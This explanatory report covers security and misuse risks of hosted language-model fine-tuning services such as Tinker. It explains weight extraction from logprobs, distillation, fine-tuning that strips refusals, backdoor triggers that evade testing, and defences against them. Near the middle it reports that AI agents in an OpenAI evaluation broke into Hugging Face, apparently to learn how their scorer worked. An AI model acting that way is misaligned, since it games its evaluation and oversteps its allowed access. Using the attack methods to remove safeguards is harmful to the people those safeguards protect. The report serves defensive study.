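Tinker's machines train adapters for several customers in the same cycle. In a correct program, this doesn't mix their data. Customer i's loss depends on Bᵢ and Aᵢ but not on customer j's adapter, so

∂Lᵢ/∂Bⱼ = 0 for any other customer j

and the same is true of Aⱼ. Customer i's examples therefore have no effect on customer j's update. A bookkeeping error could still add a gradient to the wrong adapter, and expert-choice routing would break the separation in training just as it does in inference.

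The prefix cache is less of a risk here, since every update changes the adapter and makes the old keys and values useless. A customer doing reinforcement learning can reuse a question's cache when sampling many answers to it, but those cache hits come from the customer's own requests. The risk is greater when sampling from an unmodified base model, because other customers use the same model.

A customer may still learn something from timing. If a cycle takes longer when it has more work, a customer could send identical small jobs and use their timing to estimate how much work other customers are running. This reveals much less than a matching prompt does, though a rival might find it useful to know that a large training run has started. Gu, Wu, Sun and their co-authors all measured inference, so their success rates can't be applied to training.

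### What someone on the network can see

Even without being a customer, an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network can see the size and timing of encrypted messages, though they can't read them.

Many services stream an answer one token at a time. If each token arrives in its own message, the message's size shows the token's length. For "The answer is no", the lengths would be 3, 7, 3 and 3 characters, counting the spaces before the later words. Gu and colleagues mention that Weiss and others used such lengths in 2024 to partly reconstruct encrypted answers.

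Microsoft's Whisper Leak, published in November 2025, aims only to recognise when a conversation is about a chosen topic, using a classifier trained on the sizes and timing of the messages. In Microsoft's tests on models from many providers, the classifier often separated the chosen topic from other conversations almost perfectly. An observer could use this to find people who ask about something their government forbids, without learning their exact words.

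OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding text of random length to streamed messages, which hides the length of each token. Sending several tokens together also helps. Microsoft found that such measures weaken the attack but don't stop it, because the timing and total length of the answer remain visible.

Timing can reveal more when the server uses speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Predictable text therefore arrives in bursts and surprising text more slowly, and random text doesn't hide these delays. Gu and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that used the delays to learn about answers.

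Customers who don't need to watch the answer appear can avoid most of this problem by turning streaming off, because a service reveals much less when it returns each answer in one piece. Separate caches don't change what an outside observer can learn.

### Attacks that need code on the GPU

Other attacks read or damage the GPU's memory directly. In LeftoverLocals, disclosed in January 2024, the attacker runs a program that reads a small, fast part of the GPU's memory before other data overwrites it. On some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, this memory could still hold data from another user's program. The security firm Trail of Bits used the attack to reconstruct a language model's answers. Nvidia's GPUs were not affected.

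GPUHammer, which researchers at the University of Toronto published in 2025, damages data instead of reading it. It applies an older attack called Rowhammer to the memory of an Nvidia GPU. The attacker's program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change. A single changed bit in the wrong place can ruin another customer's model by making one weight enormously larger. Error-correcting memory repairs single changed bits, but it somewhat reduces speed and capacity.

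Both attacks require a program that controls how the GPU uses its memory. A customer who rents time on a shared GPU can run such a program, but a Tinker customer chooses tokens and loss weights, and the provider's program decides where to store them and when to read them. Fixed operations therefore block both attacks unless the customer first finds a way to run code on the server.

Services that accept a graph of operations fall in between. The customer still can't choose memory addresses, but could see old data if the provider allows an unsafe operation. For example, PyTorch's `empty` creates an array without clearing its memory. If a provider let customers call `empty` and save the result, one customer might receive numbers left over from another's request. A provider can prevent this by leaving `empty` off the list of allowed operations, or by replacing it with an operation that fills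 the array with zeros.

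## What can a customer still copy or misuse through the permitted operations?

A customer can harm the provider using only the permitted operations. A rival can use ordinary answers to recover part of a closed model's weights, or to collect enough examples to imitate the model. A customer can also use ordinary training calls to teach a model to help with crimes.

### Why answers reveal weights

A language model's last step turns a hidden state into one score per token, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. If h is the hidden state and U is the last weight matrix, with one row for each token, the logits are

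z = Uh

A large model might have 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 8,192 numbers in h. Its 150,000 logits therefore can't vary independently. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same 8,192 columns of U, with the numbers in h as the weights.

In a toy model with five tokens and two hidden dimensions, the provider keeps U and the hidden states secret, and the customer sees only the logits in the last three columns.

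| Token | Row of U | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | −4 |

The third list of logits equals the second minus the first. Any fourth list would also be a multiple of the first plus a multiple of the second. A customer who collects enough lists can count how many are linearly independent and learn that the model has a hidden dimension of two.

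The customer can also recover U from the lists, up to a choice of coordinates. If the customer puts the first two lists side by side, token D's row is (0, 5), while its row in U is (2, −1). But a model that used the customer's rows for all five tokens, with its hidden states adjusted to match, would give exactly the same answers.

Services usually return logprobs instead of logits. A logprob is the logit minus a number that is the same for every possible next token after a given prompt, so subtracting token A's logprob from the others cancels that number. For prompt 1, the differences are 1, 2, −1 and 2, the same as with logits.

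Rounding errors in real outputs make every list look slightly independent of the others. Attackers therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how much each further dimension contributes. The contributions drop sharply after the true number of dimensions.

### What researchers took from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues tried this on commercial services in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI returned logprobs for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise a chosen token's logit with a setting called logit bias. The researchers used this setting to move a few tokens at a time into the list, then corrected for the bias.

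"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the whole last matrix of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, showing that they had 1,024 and 2,048 hidden dimensions, respectively. The attack also revealed the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the paper doesn't publish. The paper estimates that recovering that model's last matrix would cost less than $2,000.

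The last matrix is a small part of most models. In a model with 8 billion weights, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 4,096 hidden dimensions, it holds 524 million weights, or about 6.6 percent of the total. The attack doesn't extend to the earlier layers, because the model applies non-linear functions between them and nobody can run the last matrix on its own. The damage to OpenAI was therefore limited, but the researchers had obtained exact weights from a closed model through documented settings.

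OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it reports, which blocked the cheap version of the attack but also removed an easy way for honest customers to get the probability of an unlikely answer. The paper also described slower attacks that needed no logprobs.

### Closed weights behind a training interface

OpenAI could stop customers from combining logit bias with logprobs because few relied on it. Logprobs are harder to restrict in a training interface like Tinker's, because custom losses need them for whatever targets the customer names, including many at one position. An attacker could therefore request these logprobs directly, without logit bias.

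To learn that a model's hidden dimension is 8,192, an attacker needs the logprobs of slightly more than 8,192 tokens for each of slightly more than 8,192 prompts. That is about 67 million numbers, or 268 megabytes at four bytes each.

The provider could allow only one target per position, which would force the attacker to send a separate request for each number. With ten-token prompts, that would take about 67 million requests containing 670 million tokens in total. At the training prices Tinker charged in November 2026, this would cost about $500 for the cheapest model and $21,000 for the most expensive. A rival company could afford either, though the provider might notice so many unusual requests.

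Rounding the logprobs would also make the attack harder, but honest customers need the precision to compare the generator's logprobs with the trainer's. Rounding to one decimal place would hide mismatches thirty times as large as the harmless one in Together AI's example.

A customer who downloads an adapter can read the model's hidden dimension directly from the file. If a weight matrix is n by m, the adapter's matrix B has n rows and its matrix A has m columns, so the customer learns the dimensions of every matrix the adapter modifies. If the adapter covers all the layers, the customer also learns how many there are.

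The numbers in the file carry information too. Let x be the input to one weight matrix for one token, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. LoRA normally starts with B at zero, and the first gradient for B is then

∂L/∂B = δ(Ax)ᵀ

Each entry multiplies a number from δ, which depends on the later layers, by a number from Ax, which is a mixture of the values inside the model. Training adds up many of these products, and common optimizers also rescale them, so the finished adapter gives only imprecise information about the model. But that information concerns every layer the adapter covers, while logprobs directly expose only the last matrix. It is hard to say how much of a large model someone could reconstruct from many small adapters. A provider with closed weights would do well to keep the optimizer's state on its own servers, because that state usually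 includes running averages of the gradients.

None of this matters for most of Tinker's models, whose base weights are public, but it did matter for Inkling 2 Small while its weights were closed. Tinker normally lets customers download their checkpoints at any time, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook* includes code that does this in a few lines. Customers could download their Inkling 2 Small checkpoints only after the company had released the model's weights, according to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

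The company doesn't explain the delay. An adapter is useless without its base model, so customers lost little by waiting. The delay also kept the adapters' shapes and weights away from anyone who wanted to study the closed model. It didn't affect logprobs, which the training calls normally return, unless the company made an unannounced exception.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the company's own models, including on Tinker, where it overrides the general service terms if the two conflict. It prohibits many harmful uses, but it has no clause against reconstructing a model's weights or training a rival model on its answers. A company that meant to keep its weights closed would need such a clause, but it would have been of little use for Inkling 2 Small, because Thinking Machines Lab planned to publish that model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which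 lets anyone copy and modify them.

### Copying behaviour instead of weights

A rival can send a model many prompts, collect the answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The copy learns to answer in a similar way. It has different weights and may have a different design, but a rival usually doesn't need the exact weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

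| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

The approximately 16 million exchanges average fewer than 700 per account, which a legitimate automated customer could easily exceed in a day. A limit on each account would hardly have slowed the companies down. The numbers and the accusation both come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies.

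A provider can't prevent distillation by offering fewer operations, because answering prompts is the service it sells. Anthropic said it would look for suspicious patterns across accounts, check new accounts more strictly and share what it learned with other companies.

Logprobs make distillation more efficient. In October 2025, Thinking Machines described on-policy distillation, which it recommends for training small models cheaply. The small model (the student) writes an answer, and a large model (the teacher) returns a logprob for each token in it. The customer subtracts the student's logprob from the teacher's and uses the difference as the token's advantage. If the student gave a token a probability of 40 percent and the teacher gives it 10 percent, the advantage is about −1.4, and training makes the student less likely to use that token.

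When a teacher model returns logprobs for a student model's 500-token answer, the student gets 500 corrections, one per token, whereas a grader that marks the whole answer gives one score. The two models have to split text into the same tokens, or their logprobs can't be compared token by token. The only other requirement is that the teacher return logprobs for text it is given, so even a closed model that nobody can train or download can serve as the teacher.

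### Harmful training through ordinary calls

Thinking Machines held back Inkling 2 Small's weights until outside testers had finished checking the model's safety. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that a company can't take back weights once it has published them, and so should widen access in stages, including monitored API access and hosted fine-tuning. How much safety hosted fine-tuning adds depends on whether the provider can recognise harmful training.

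Chat models refuse dangerous requests because their developers trained them to, and further training can undo this. To compute the cross-entropy loss, the server multiplies each token's logprob by a weight and adds up the results. It does this in the same way whether the text is harmless or explains how to make a poison.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, going through them five times. The training cost less than $0.20, and the model then complied with most of the harmful requests in their test. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals, though less severely.

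In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the second effect on newer models. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 complied with 1.5 percent of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 14.5 percent after 20 passes through a set of school maths problems, and 45 percent after 20 passes through examples of database queries.

These customers would have done nothing wrong, and inspecting their data would have revealed nothing objectionable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradients for the task and for safety often conflict. When they do, each training step that improves the model's database queries also makes it slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests.

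### Checks before, during and after training

A provider can scan the customer's examples before training, change the training process, or test the finished model. OpenAI and Microsoft have scanned uploaded data for harmful content and tested fine-tuned models before letting customers deploy them. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that harmful training can get past commercial providers' checks.

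Most of the defences that work during training mix the customer's goal with a safety goal:

α × safety loss + (1 − α) × customer's loss

The safety loss comes from examples in which the model refuses harmful requests, and the provider sets α between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues tested four such defences. They trained Llama 3.1 on 100 harmful examples and measured how many harmful requests it then answered.

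| Defence | How it works | After 5 passes | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| SafeTune | Adds refusals to the customer's data | 25.4% | 36.3% | 64.7% |
| Lisa | Switches between the customer's data and refusals | 12.0% | 26.5% | 55.8% |
| BackdoorAlign | Trains refusals on a secret phrase that the provider later adds to prompts | 10.0% | 15.4% | 46.3% |
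| DeepAlign | Limits changes to the first tokens of an answer | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |

All four defenses helped but weakened as training went on. Even with DeepAlign, the best of them, the model answered about a quarter of the harmful requests after 20 passes. It answered almost the same share, 25 percent, after 20 passes through the harmless database examples. A provider that judged customers by the resulting model could hardly have told which customer had used the harmless examples.

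The provider also has to choose α before it knows how that choice will affect training on the customer's task. In the experiments with Llama, a fairly wide range of values worked for programming tasks, but only a narrow range worked for maths. A provider with thousands of customers can't tune α by hand for each one. If it chooses a value that favours safety too much, customers pay for training that doesn't teach the model their task.

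Zhang and colleagues propose to remove only the part of the customer's gradient that conflicts with safety. In the simplest case, let g be the customer's gradient and let s be the direction of the safety gradient, scaled to length 1. If the product g · s is negative, a training step would make the model less safe, and the server uses this gradient instead:

g′ = g − (g · s)s

For example, if g is (3, −1) and s is (0, 1), their dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The model still learns most of what the customer wanted, and to a first approximation the step leaves the safety loss unchanged. The method relies on the finding that safety gradients occupy only a few directions, so the correction removes little else. One refusal example was enough to estimate the main direction.

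The researchers report that this kept nearly all of the original safety with little loss on the customer's task, even when the data was harmful. They compared it with defences they wanted to improve on, using models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The much larger models on services like Tinker may not behave the same way.

A second defence from 2026 works on attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. Many of a model's attention heads (the parts that do this) give an outsized share to one token, often the first, which researchers call a sink. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, found that some heads favour the sink more strongly when the answer is harmful than when it is a refusal. If dₕ is this difference for head h, their method adds a penalty to the customer's loss:

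λ × the average of max(0, dₕ) over all heads

Negative differences count as zero, so two heads with differences of 0.2 and −0.1 would give an average of 0.1. λ sets the weight of the penalty. On average, the method lowered the share of unsafe answers by 5.5 to 11.4 percent compared with six earlier defences, and accuracy on the customers' tasks stayed about the same.

That is a moderate gain, and the explanation is less convincing than the result. Liu and colleagues report in one place that switching off the heads with positive differences makes the model less harmful, and in another that it makes the model more harmful. This may be a writing error, but the penalty could also work for some other reason.

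Their experiments also show that a small share of harmful examples in the data can make a model less safe. Without a defence, a model trained on 1,000 harmless examples answered 15.1 percent of malicious requests unsafely. The rate rose to 21 percent when 50 of the 1,000 examples were harmful, and to 27.6 percent when 100 were. The researchers assume that the provider can't pick out the harmful examples, which is fair for a defence meant to work when scanning has failed.

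Adding more checks may not make up for the weakness of one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested attacks and defences from different stages against each other and found that a defence built for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another. The results also depended on the model. Some attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on newer ones, and an attack that others had reported as almost perfect on larger models failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion weights. A provider therefore can't assume that a defence's published success rate will hold for its own models, and has to test the defence on each model it offers.

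### Why custom losses are harder to screen

In a ready-made training job, the provider has the whole dataset before training starts and knows what the training program will do with it. Zhang and colleagues rely on this. Their attacker can upload any examples but can't change the loss or how the model learns from it.

A Tinker customer can change both. The data arrives in batches, and in reinforcement learning much of it doesn't exist when the run begins, because the model generates its answers during training. The provider therefore can't approve the run in advance, and has to either judge each batch as it arrives or review the run after it has changed the adapter.

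Text is also weaker evidence of what a customer is teaching the model when each token has its own weight. With DPO, a company that wants a safer model may use a harmful answer as the rejected half of a pair. A scanner that reads only text would flag this customer, even though the training teaches the model to avoid that content. To judge the batch correctly, the scanner would have to account for the signs of the weights and work out their combined effect over many batches. When the loss function stays on the customer's machine, the provider doesn't have the formula that would explain the weights.

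Token-level input creates a smaller difficulty for detecting misuse. The provider has the tokenizer, so it can turn token numbers back into text. But a Datum can hold any sequence of tokens, with weights anywhere in it, and doesn't need the labelled question and answer found in chat data. Detectors built for ordinary conversations may do poorly on such sequences.

Scores in reinforcement learning are also hard to interpret without the reward code. A high score might mean that an answer was polite, that a program passed its tests, or that a model successfully deceived someone. Even training a model to deceive can be legitimate, because safety researchers sometimes train models to misbehave so they can study them. Thinking Machines Lab's acceptable use policy forbids customers from removing a model's safeguards to do something the policy prohibits. To apply that rule, the company has to know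 what a customer intends, which it often can't determine from tokens and scores.

Whatever loss the customer uses, the server calculates the gradient for the adapter, so the provider could correct that gradient as Zhang and colleagues propose. This would require extra computation for the safety gradient. Customers would also no longer get the gradient of the loss they wrote, which is the main reason to use a custom loss, so the provider would at least have to disclose the correction.

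Testing the adapter is simpler, because the test doesn't depend on the loss or on how the customer formatted the data. The provider can load the adapter, ask it 300 harmful questions and check the answers. At 100 tokens per answer, the answers total 30,000 tokens, a small number compared with the many millions in a training run. The provider could repeat the test on every checkpoint and refuse to serve or export an adapter that fails.

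Such a test can miss a backdoor, where a model has been trained to misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger. Li and colleagues note that triggers now include topics and long passages as well as single words, so a provider can't try them all. Filters on the model's answers can catch some of what the test misses, but only while the model runs on the provider's servers.

Providers have less to gain from screening when the base model is public. A customer turned away by Tinker can train the same Qwen model on rented GPUs, though the largest models require far more money and skill. Thinking Machines Lab therefore also assessed what its first Inkling models could do without their safeguards. It ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the models' most dangerous abilities, alongside its own tests and those of four outside organisations. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was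 unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models.

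## What can the provider, or someone who breaks into it, see and change?

A provider must be able to read a customer's training data to screen it for harmful content. During an ordinary job on a service like Tinker, the provider holds nearly everything except the code on the customer's own machine, and so does an intruder who controls the right servers.

| What the provider holds | What a reader can learn | What someone could do by changing it |
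|---|---|---|
| Tokens of prompts and answers | The text | Add, remove or reword training examples |
| The weight or advantage of each token | Which answers the customer rewards | Teach the model the opposite |
| The adapter in GPU memory | What the model has learned so far | Weaken the model or plant a backdoor |
| Stored checkpoints | The same, at several stages of the run | Swap one version for another |
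| Logs | Times, token counts and errors, sometimes text | Remove the traces of a break-in |

Sending tokens instead of text hides nothing from the provider. Fireworks' *Secure Training* advertises that its trainer never receives raw prompt text in reinforcement learning, but adds that the tokens it receives instead are the customer's data.

Small changes can do a lot of damage. An intruder who reversed the signs of the weights in the earlier DPO example would train the model to give the answers the customer had rejected.

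### Why encryption doesn't help here

Providers encrypt customers' data on its way to the server and on disk. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists the usual methods, TLS for connections and AES-256 for storage. TLS prevents eavesdroppers from reading messages in transit, but the provider's machine decrypts each message when it arrives. Disk encryption protects the data if someone steals the disk, but the training program can still read it, and so can an attacker who has taken over that program.

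The program needs the actual token numbers. To process token 9,226, it has to look up row 9,226 of the model's embedding table, and a scrambled number would give it the wrong row. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for training large models. The main practical alternative is a trusted execution environment, which shields a program's memory from the machine's operator.

Customers can limit how long their stored data stays readable. Fireworks lets them keep the encryption key in their own cloud account, so its servers must send a request to that account each time they decrypt a stored dataset or checkpoint. If a customer withdraws permission, Fireworks can no longer decrypt the stored files. Customers can also leave the dataset in their own storage, where Fireworks reads it during the job without keeping a copy. Neither option affects data already in the server's memory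 or copies an intruder has already made.

### What providers promise

The server has to read the data, so customers depend on what the company promises to do with it. The table draws on Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* of January 2026, Fireworks' training guide and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It takes OpenAI's ordinary retention periods from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

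| | Tinker | Fireworks (training) | OpenAI (API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' data | Never | Never for its own or shared models | Only if the customer opts in |
| Retention | As long as the service needs it; 30 days for export after the contract ends | Checkpoints and logs for 30 days; uploaded datasets until the customer deletes them | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or not at all for eligible customers; fine-tuning files until the customer deletes them |
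| Staff access | Staff who need it; automated or manual review for misuse | The guide sets no rule | None under zero retention, except to images flagged as possible child abuse |
| Subcontractors | Google Cloud, Cloudflare, WorkOS, OpenAI | Google Cloud stores uploaded datasets | Service providers, over encrypted connections |

The longer a provider keeps data, the more an intruder can take. Someone who spends one day inside a service that deletes prompts and answers immediately gets about a day's worth. If the service logs them for 30 days, the same intruder gets about a month's worth.

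Tinker's list of subcontractors includes OpenAI, for its moderation service, but doesn't specify which content OpenAI receives. Customers who chose Tinker partly to keep their data away from larger AI companies may not expect OpenAI to be on the list. Thinking Machines Lab gives 14 days' notice before it adds a subcontractor, and customers can object on grounds of security or privacy law.

The promise not to train on customer content is firm, but the same document lets the company anonymise personal data from that content and process it "for its own purposes", which is in some tension with the promise. The standard terms also forbid customers from uploading health, financial and other sensitive information, so a hospital or bank would probably need a separate enterprise agreement, which takes precedence over the standard terms.

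If an ordinary mistake leaks a customer's secret dataset, the standard terms cap compensation at the customer's fees for the past 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, fraud, wilful misconduct or violations of law. Once a year, customers may inspect how the company handles personal data, with 30 days' notice and an agreed scope, though the company may offer an independent auditor's report instead. Such an inspection can find missing procedures but would be unlikely to find a copy of the data that an employee made months earlier.

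A company's promises can also differ between its services. Thinking Machines Lab's *TML Free Research API Tier Privacy Notice* covers free access to the company's own models through other companies' interfaces. Under this notice, the company may train on prompts and answers.

A provider's terms can also differ between models. Anthropic's commercial terms rule out training on customers' content, but its *Service Specific Terms* let it designate certain models as "Covered Models". Anthropic may keep and review what customers send to these models, even if it has promised a customer zero retention elsewhere.

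OpenAI previewed a different approach in August 2026. Automated systems would look for misuse across a customer's related requests and report only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI's staff. The content would stay on the customer's infrastructure or, in a version still in development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. Employees would not see the content, but the automated system would still have to read it, so an intruder who took over that system could presumably read it too.

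### Which threats Tinker's controls address

Thinking Machines Lab's written terms cover its own conduct. The controls that Thinking Machines described in October 2026 mostly protect customers from other people.

| Control | Main threat |
|---|---|
| Projects that only members can open | A colleague, or a thief with a colleague's account, reads another team's work |
| Roles within a project | A stolen key or a careless user changes or deletes work |
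| Single sign-on | A weak password, or an account that stays active after its owner leaves |
| Audit log | Misuse that nobody notices at the time |
| Encryption | A stolen disk or an intercepted message |
| Private network connection | An observer on the public internet |

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Data Model & Permissions*, only the person who started a session can run training steps in it, so even an administrator can't interfere with a colleague's running job. Only a project's managers can delete its checkpoints. A user who asks for a project they can't access gets the same error as for one that doesn't exist, so they can't find out which projects exist by guessing.

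The role for running finished models also permits reading their checkpoints, so someone who steals an application's key may be able to copy the adapter as well as use it.

If an organisation has turned on backups, its members can restore a deleted checkpoint. This helps against accidental or malicious deletion, but backups also keep data that the customer wanted to remove.

An audit log is most useful against the provider's own staff if it records what they do. OpenAI's log for API customers records administrative events and changes to an organisation's settings. Mistral's *Audit logs reference* has a single category that includes both actions by Mistral's staff and automated processes. Thinking Machines' announcement mentions a log but doesn't specify whether it records staff actions.

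All of these controls run in the provider's software, so someone with full control of that software can get around them. Thinking Machines Lab lists internal measures against intruders and its own staff, such as hardware login tokens, separated networks and monitored logs. These measures are aimed at this threat, but customers can do little to check that they work.

### Failures without customer code

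On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the problem to the software that connected its servers to Redis, a fast temporary store for users' data. Many requests shared a few connections, and each connection returned its replies in order:

1. A server asked for Anna's data over a shared connection, then cancelled the request.
2. The reply arrived anyway and stayed in the connection.
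3. The server used the same connection to ask for Ben's data, and received Anna's.

The bug already existed, but a change that day greatly increased the number of cancelled requests. OpenAI also found that the bug might have exposed payment details, though not full card numbers, of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI added checks that the data belongs to the user who requested it.

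Nobody attacked the service or ran code on it. A provider of fixed operations could make the same mistake and return one customer's answer or logprobs to another.

In January 2025, Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys, and anyone who found it could run commands on it. DeepSeek blocked public access soon after Wiz reported the problem. Logs are easy to overlook because companies keep them to find faults, but they can contain a second copy of what customers sent.

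OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations had broken into Hugging Face in July. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be looking for information about how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Serving a different model

A provider can also harm customers by returning wrong results. It can save money by quietly replacing a model with a smaller one or by storing each weight less precisely (quantization). At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the server reads a quarter as much weight data for each token, but the answers may get worse.

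A customer can't tell from a few answers whether the provider has changed the model, because most models give different answers to the same prompt anyway. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical approach. The customer collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

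Their best test lines up two answers and counts the positions where they match. It calculates

distance = agreement within the trusted answers + agreement within the service's answers − 2 × agreement between the two sets

Suppose two trusted answers match at 40 percent of positions on average, two answers from the service match at 48 percent, and a trusted answer and one from the service match at 36 percent. The distance is then 0.40 + 0.48 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.16. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. The researchers repeatedly compared the trusted model with itself to see how large a distance chance alone can produce.

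In simulations with 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test detected quantization and watermarking in a median of 77.4 percent of trials, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected every swap between models from different families, but it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75 percent of the time. A customer who paid for the larger model and got the smaller one would therefore miss the swap in one test out of four.

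Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models.

| Company | Endpoints that failed |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 |
| Amazon | 3 |
| Groq | 2 |
| Fireworks | 1 |
| Replicate | 1 |
| Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI | 0 |

Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A test can fail because of quantization, a watermark or a mistake in the settings, and the result doesn't identify the cause or show that the answers are worse. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that the researchers shared nothing with Together AI before publication.

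*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a more recent audit, examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. It used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to try to identify the model behind each service, and Gao and colleagues' test to compare answers with those of the official service. The test covered eight model configurations from three shadow services. At one of these services, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from the official versions on maths and science questions, and the fingerprinting results agreed.

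According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service as honest. One reason is that the distance depends on the square of the difference between the two sets. If a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, the expected distance is one-hundredth of what it would be if it sent them all. A provider that recognised the test prompts could also use the correct model just for those.

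Tinker customers can run a stronger check than this because they get logprobs. They can send the same text to Tinker and to a copy of the public model on a rented GPU, then compare the logprobs token by token. For a fine-tuned model, they would first load their downloaded adapter into the copy. Small differences are normal, but a consistent gap across thousands of tokens would be hard to explain by rounding.

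### Wrong answers by mistake

Even a company that serves its own model can degrade it without noticing. In September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about faults that had affected Claude since August:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16 percent in the worst hour after an unrelated change on 29 August.
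- A faulty setting on some servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense, so English answers could suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- A change to how servers chose the next token exposed a bug in a compiler, which sometimes dropped the most likely token.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, and users' complaints were confusing because different faults affected different people. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its account supports the view that the faults were accidental, but a customer who saw only the worse answers couldn't have told a mistake from deliberate cost-cutting.

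### Can a customer check a training step?

Training is harder to check than inference because it changes the adapter, and the customer doesn't know in advance what the result should look like.

A customer can partly check what the provider trained on by adding a random string of 20 letters to the training data. If each letter is one token, a model that has never seen the string and guesses evenly among 26 letters gives it a total logprob of about −65. If the logprob rises close to zero during training, the provider must have used the example. This check doesn't show what else the provider, or an intruder, may have added.

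The stronger check is to repeat a training step elsewhere. The customer saves a checkpoint before and after the step, runs the same batch from the first checkpoint on a rented GPU, and compares the resulting adapter with the one in the second checkpoint. The base model must be public, and without the optimizer's state the customer has to repeat the run from the beginning.

Rounding differences, like those between Tinker's own sampler and trainer, keep the two results from matching exactly. Some optimizers, such as Adam, make the mismatch worse. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the same amount, however small its gradient, so if rounding flips the sign of a tiny gradient, the weight moves a full step in the wrong direction. The customer therefore has to tolerate some differences, and a careful attacker could try to keep a change within that tolerance.

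Repeating every step would defeat the purpose of renting the service, so the customer would check only a sample. Tinker's free storage plan allows up to 100 checkpoints, enough for 50 steps with one before and one after each. If the provider cut corners on 5 percent of all steps, the chance of catching it at least once would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

If an intruder changed a single step out of 10,000, the chance of detecting it would be 0.5 percent. Repeating random steps is therefore a reasonable way to detect habitual cheating, but it would probably miss this kind of sabotage.

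Saving a checkpoint just before a step could also alert a dishonest provider to do that step properly. The customer can avoid this by saving after every step and choosing later which steps to repeat. At half a gigabyte per checkpoint, 10,000 steps would take up 5,000 gigabytes and cost $500 a month at Tinker's price of $0.10 per gigabyte. The customer would also have to download the relevant checkpoints promptly, because the provider can change the copies it stores.

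A cryptographic proof can show that a computation was done correctly, and the customer could check it without repeating the computation. Producing the proof requires the provider's cooperation and a great deal of extra computation. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to produce a proof for one prediction by an image model. Newer systems are faster, but a training step adds a backward pass and an optimizer update to the forward pass used for prediction, and a training run contains thousands of steps.

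## Can hardware keep customer data from the company that runs the servers?

A training program has to read a customer's tokens, but the company that owns the machine doesn't need to, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) can prevent its staff, including administrators, from doing so. Anthropic gives two reasons to run AI models in a TEE. One is to prove that users' data stays private, and the other is to protect Anthropic's own model weights from theft.

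### How a customer decides to trust a machine

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the protection works in four steps:

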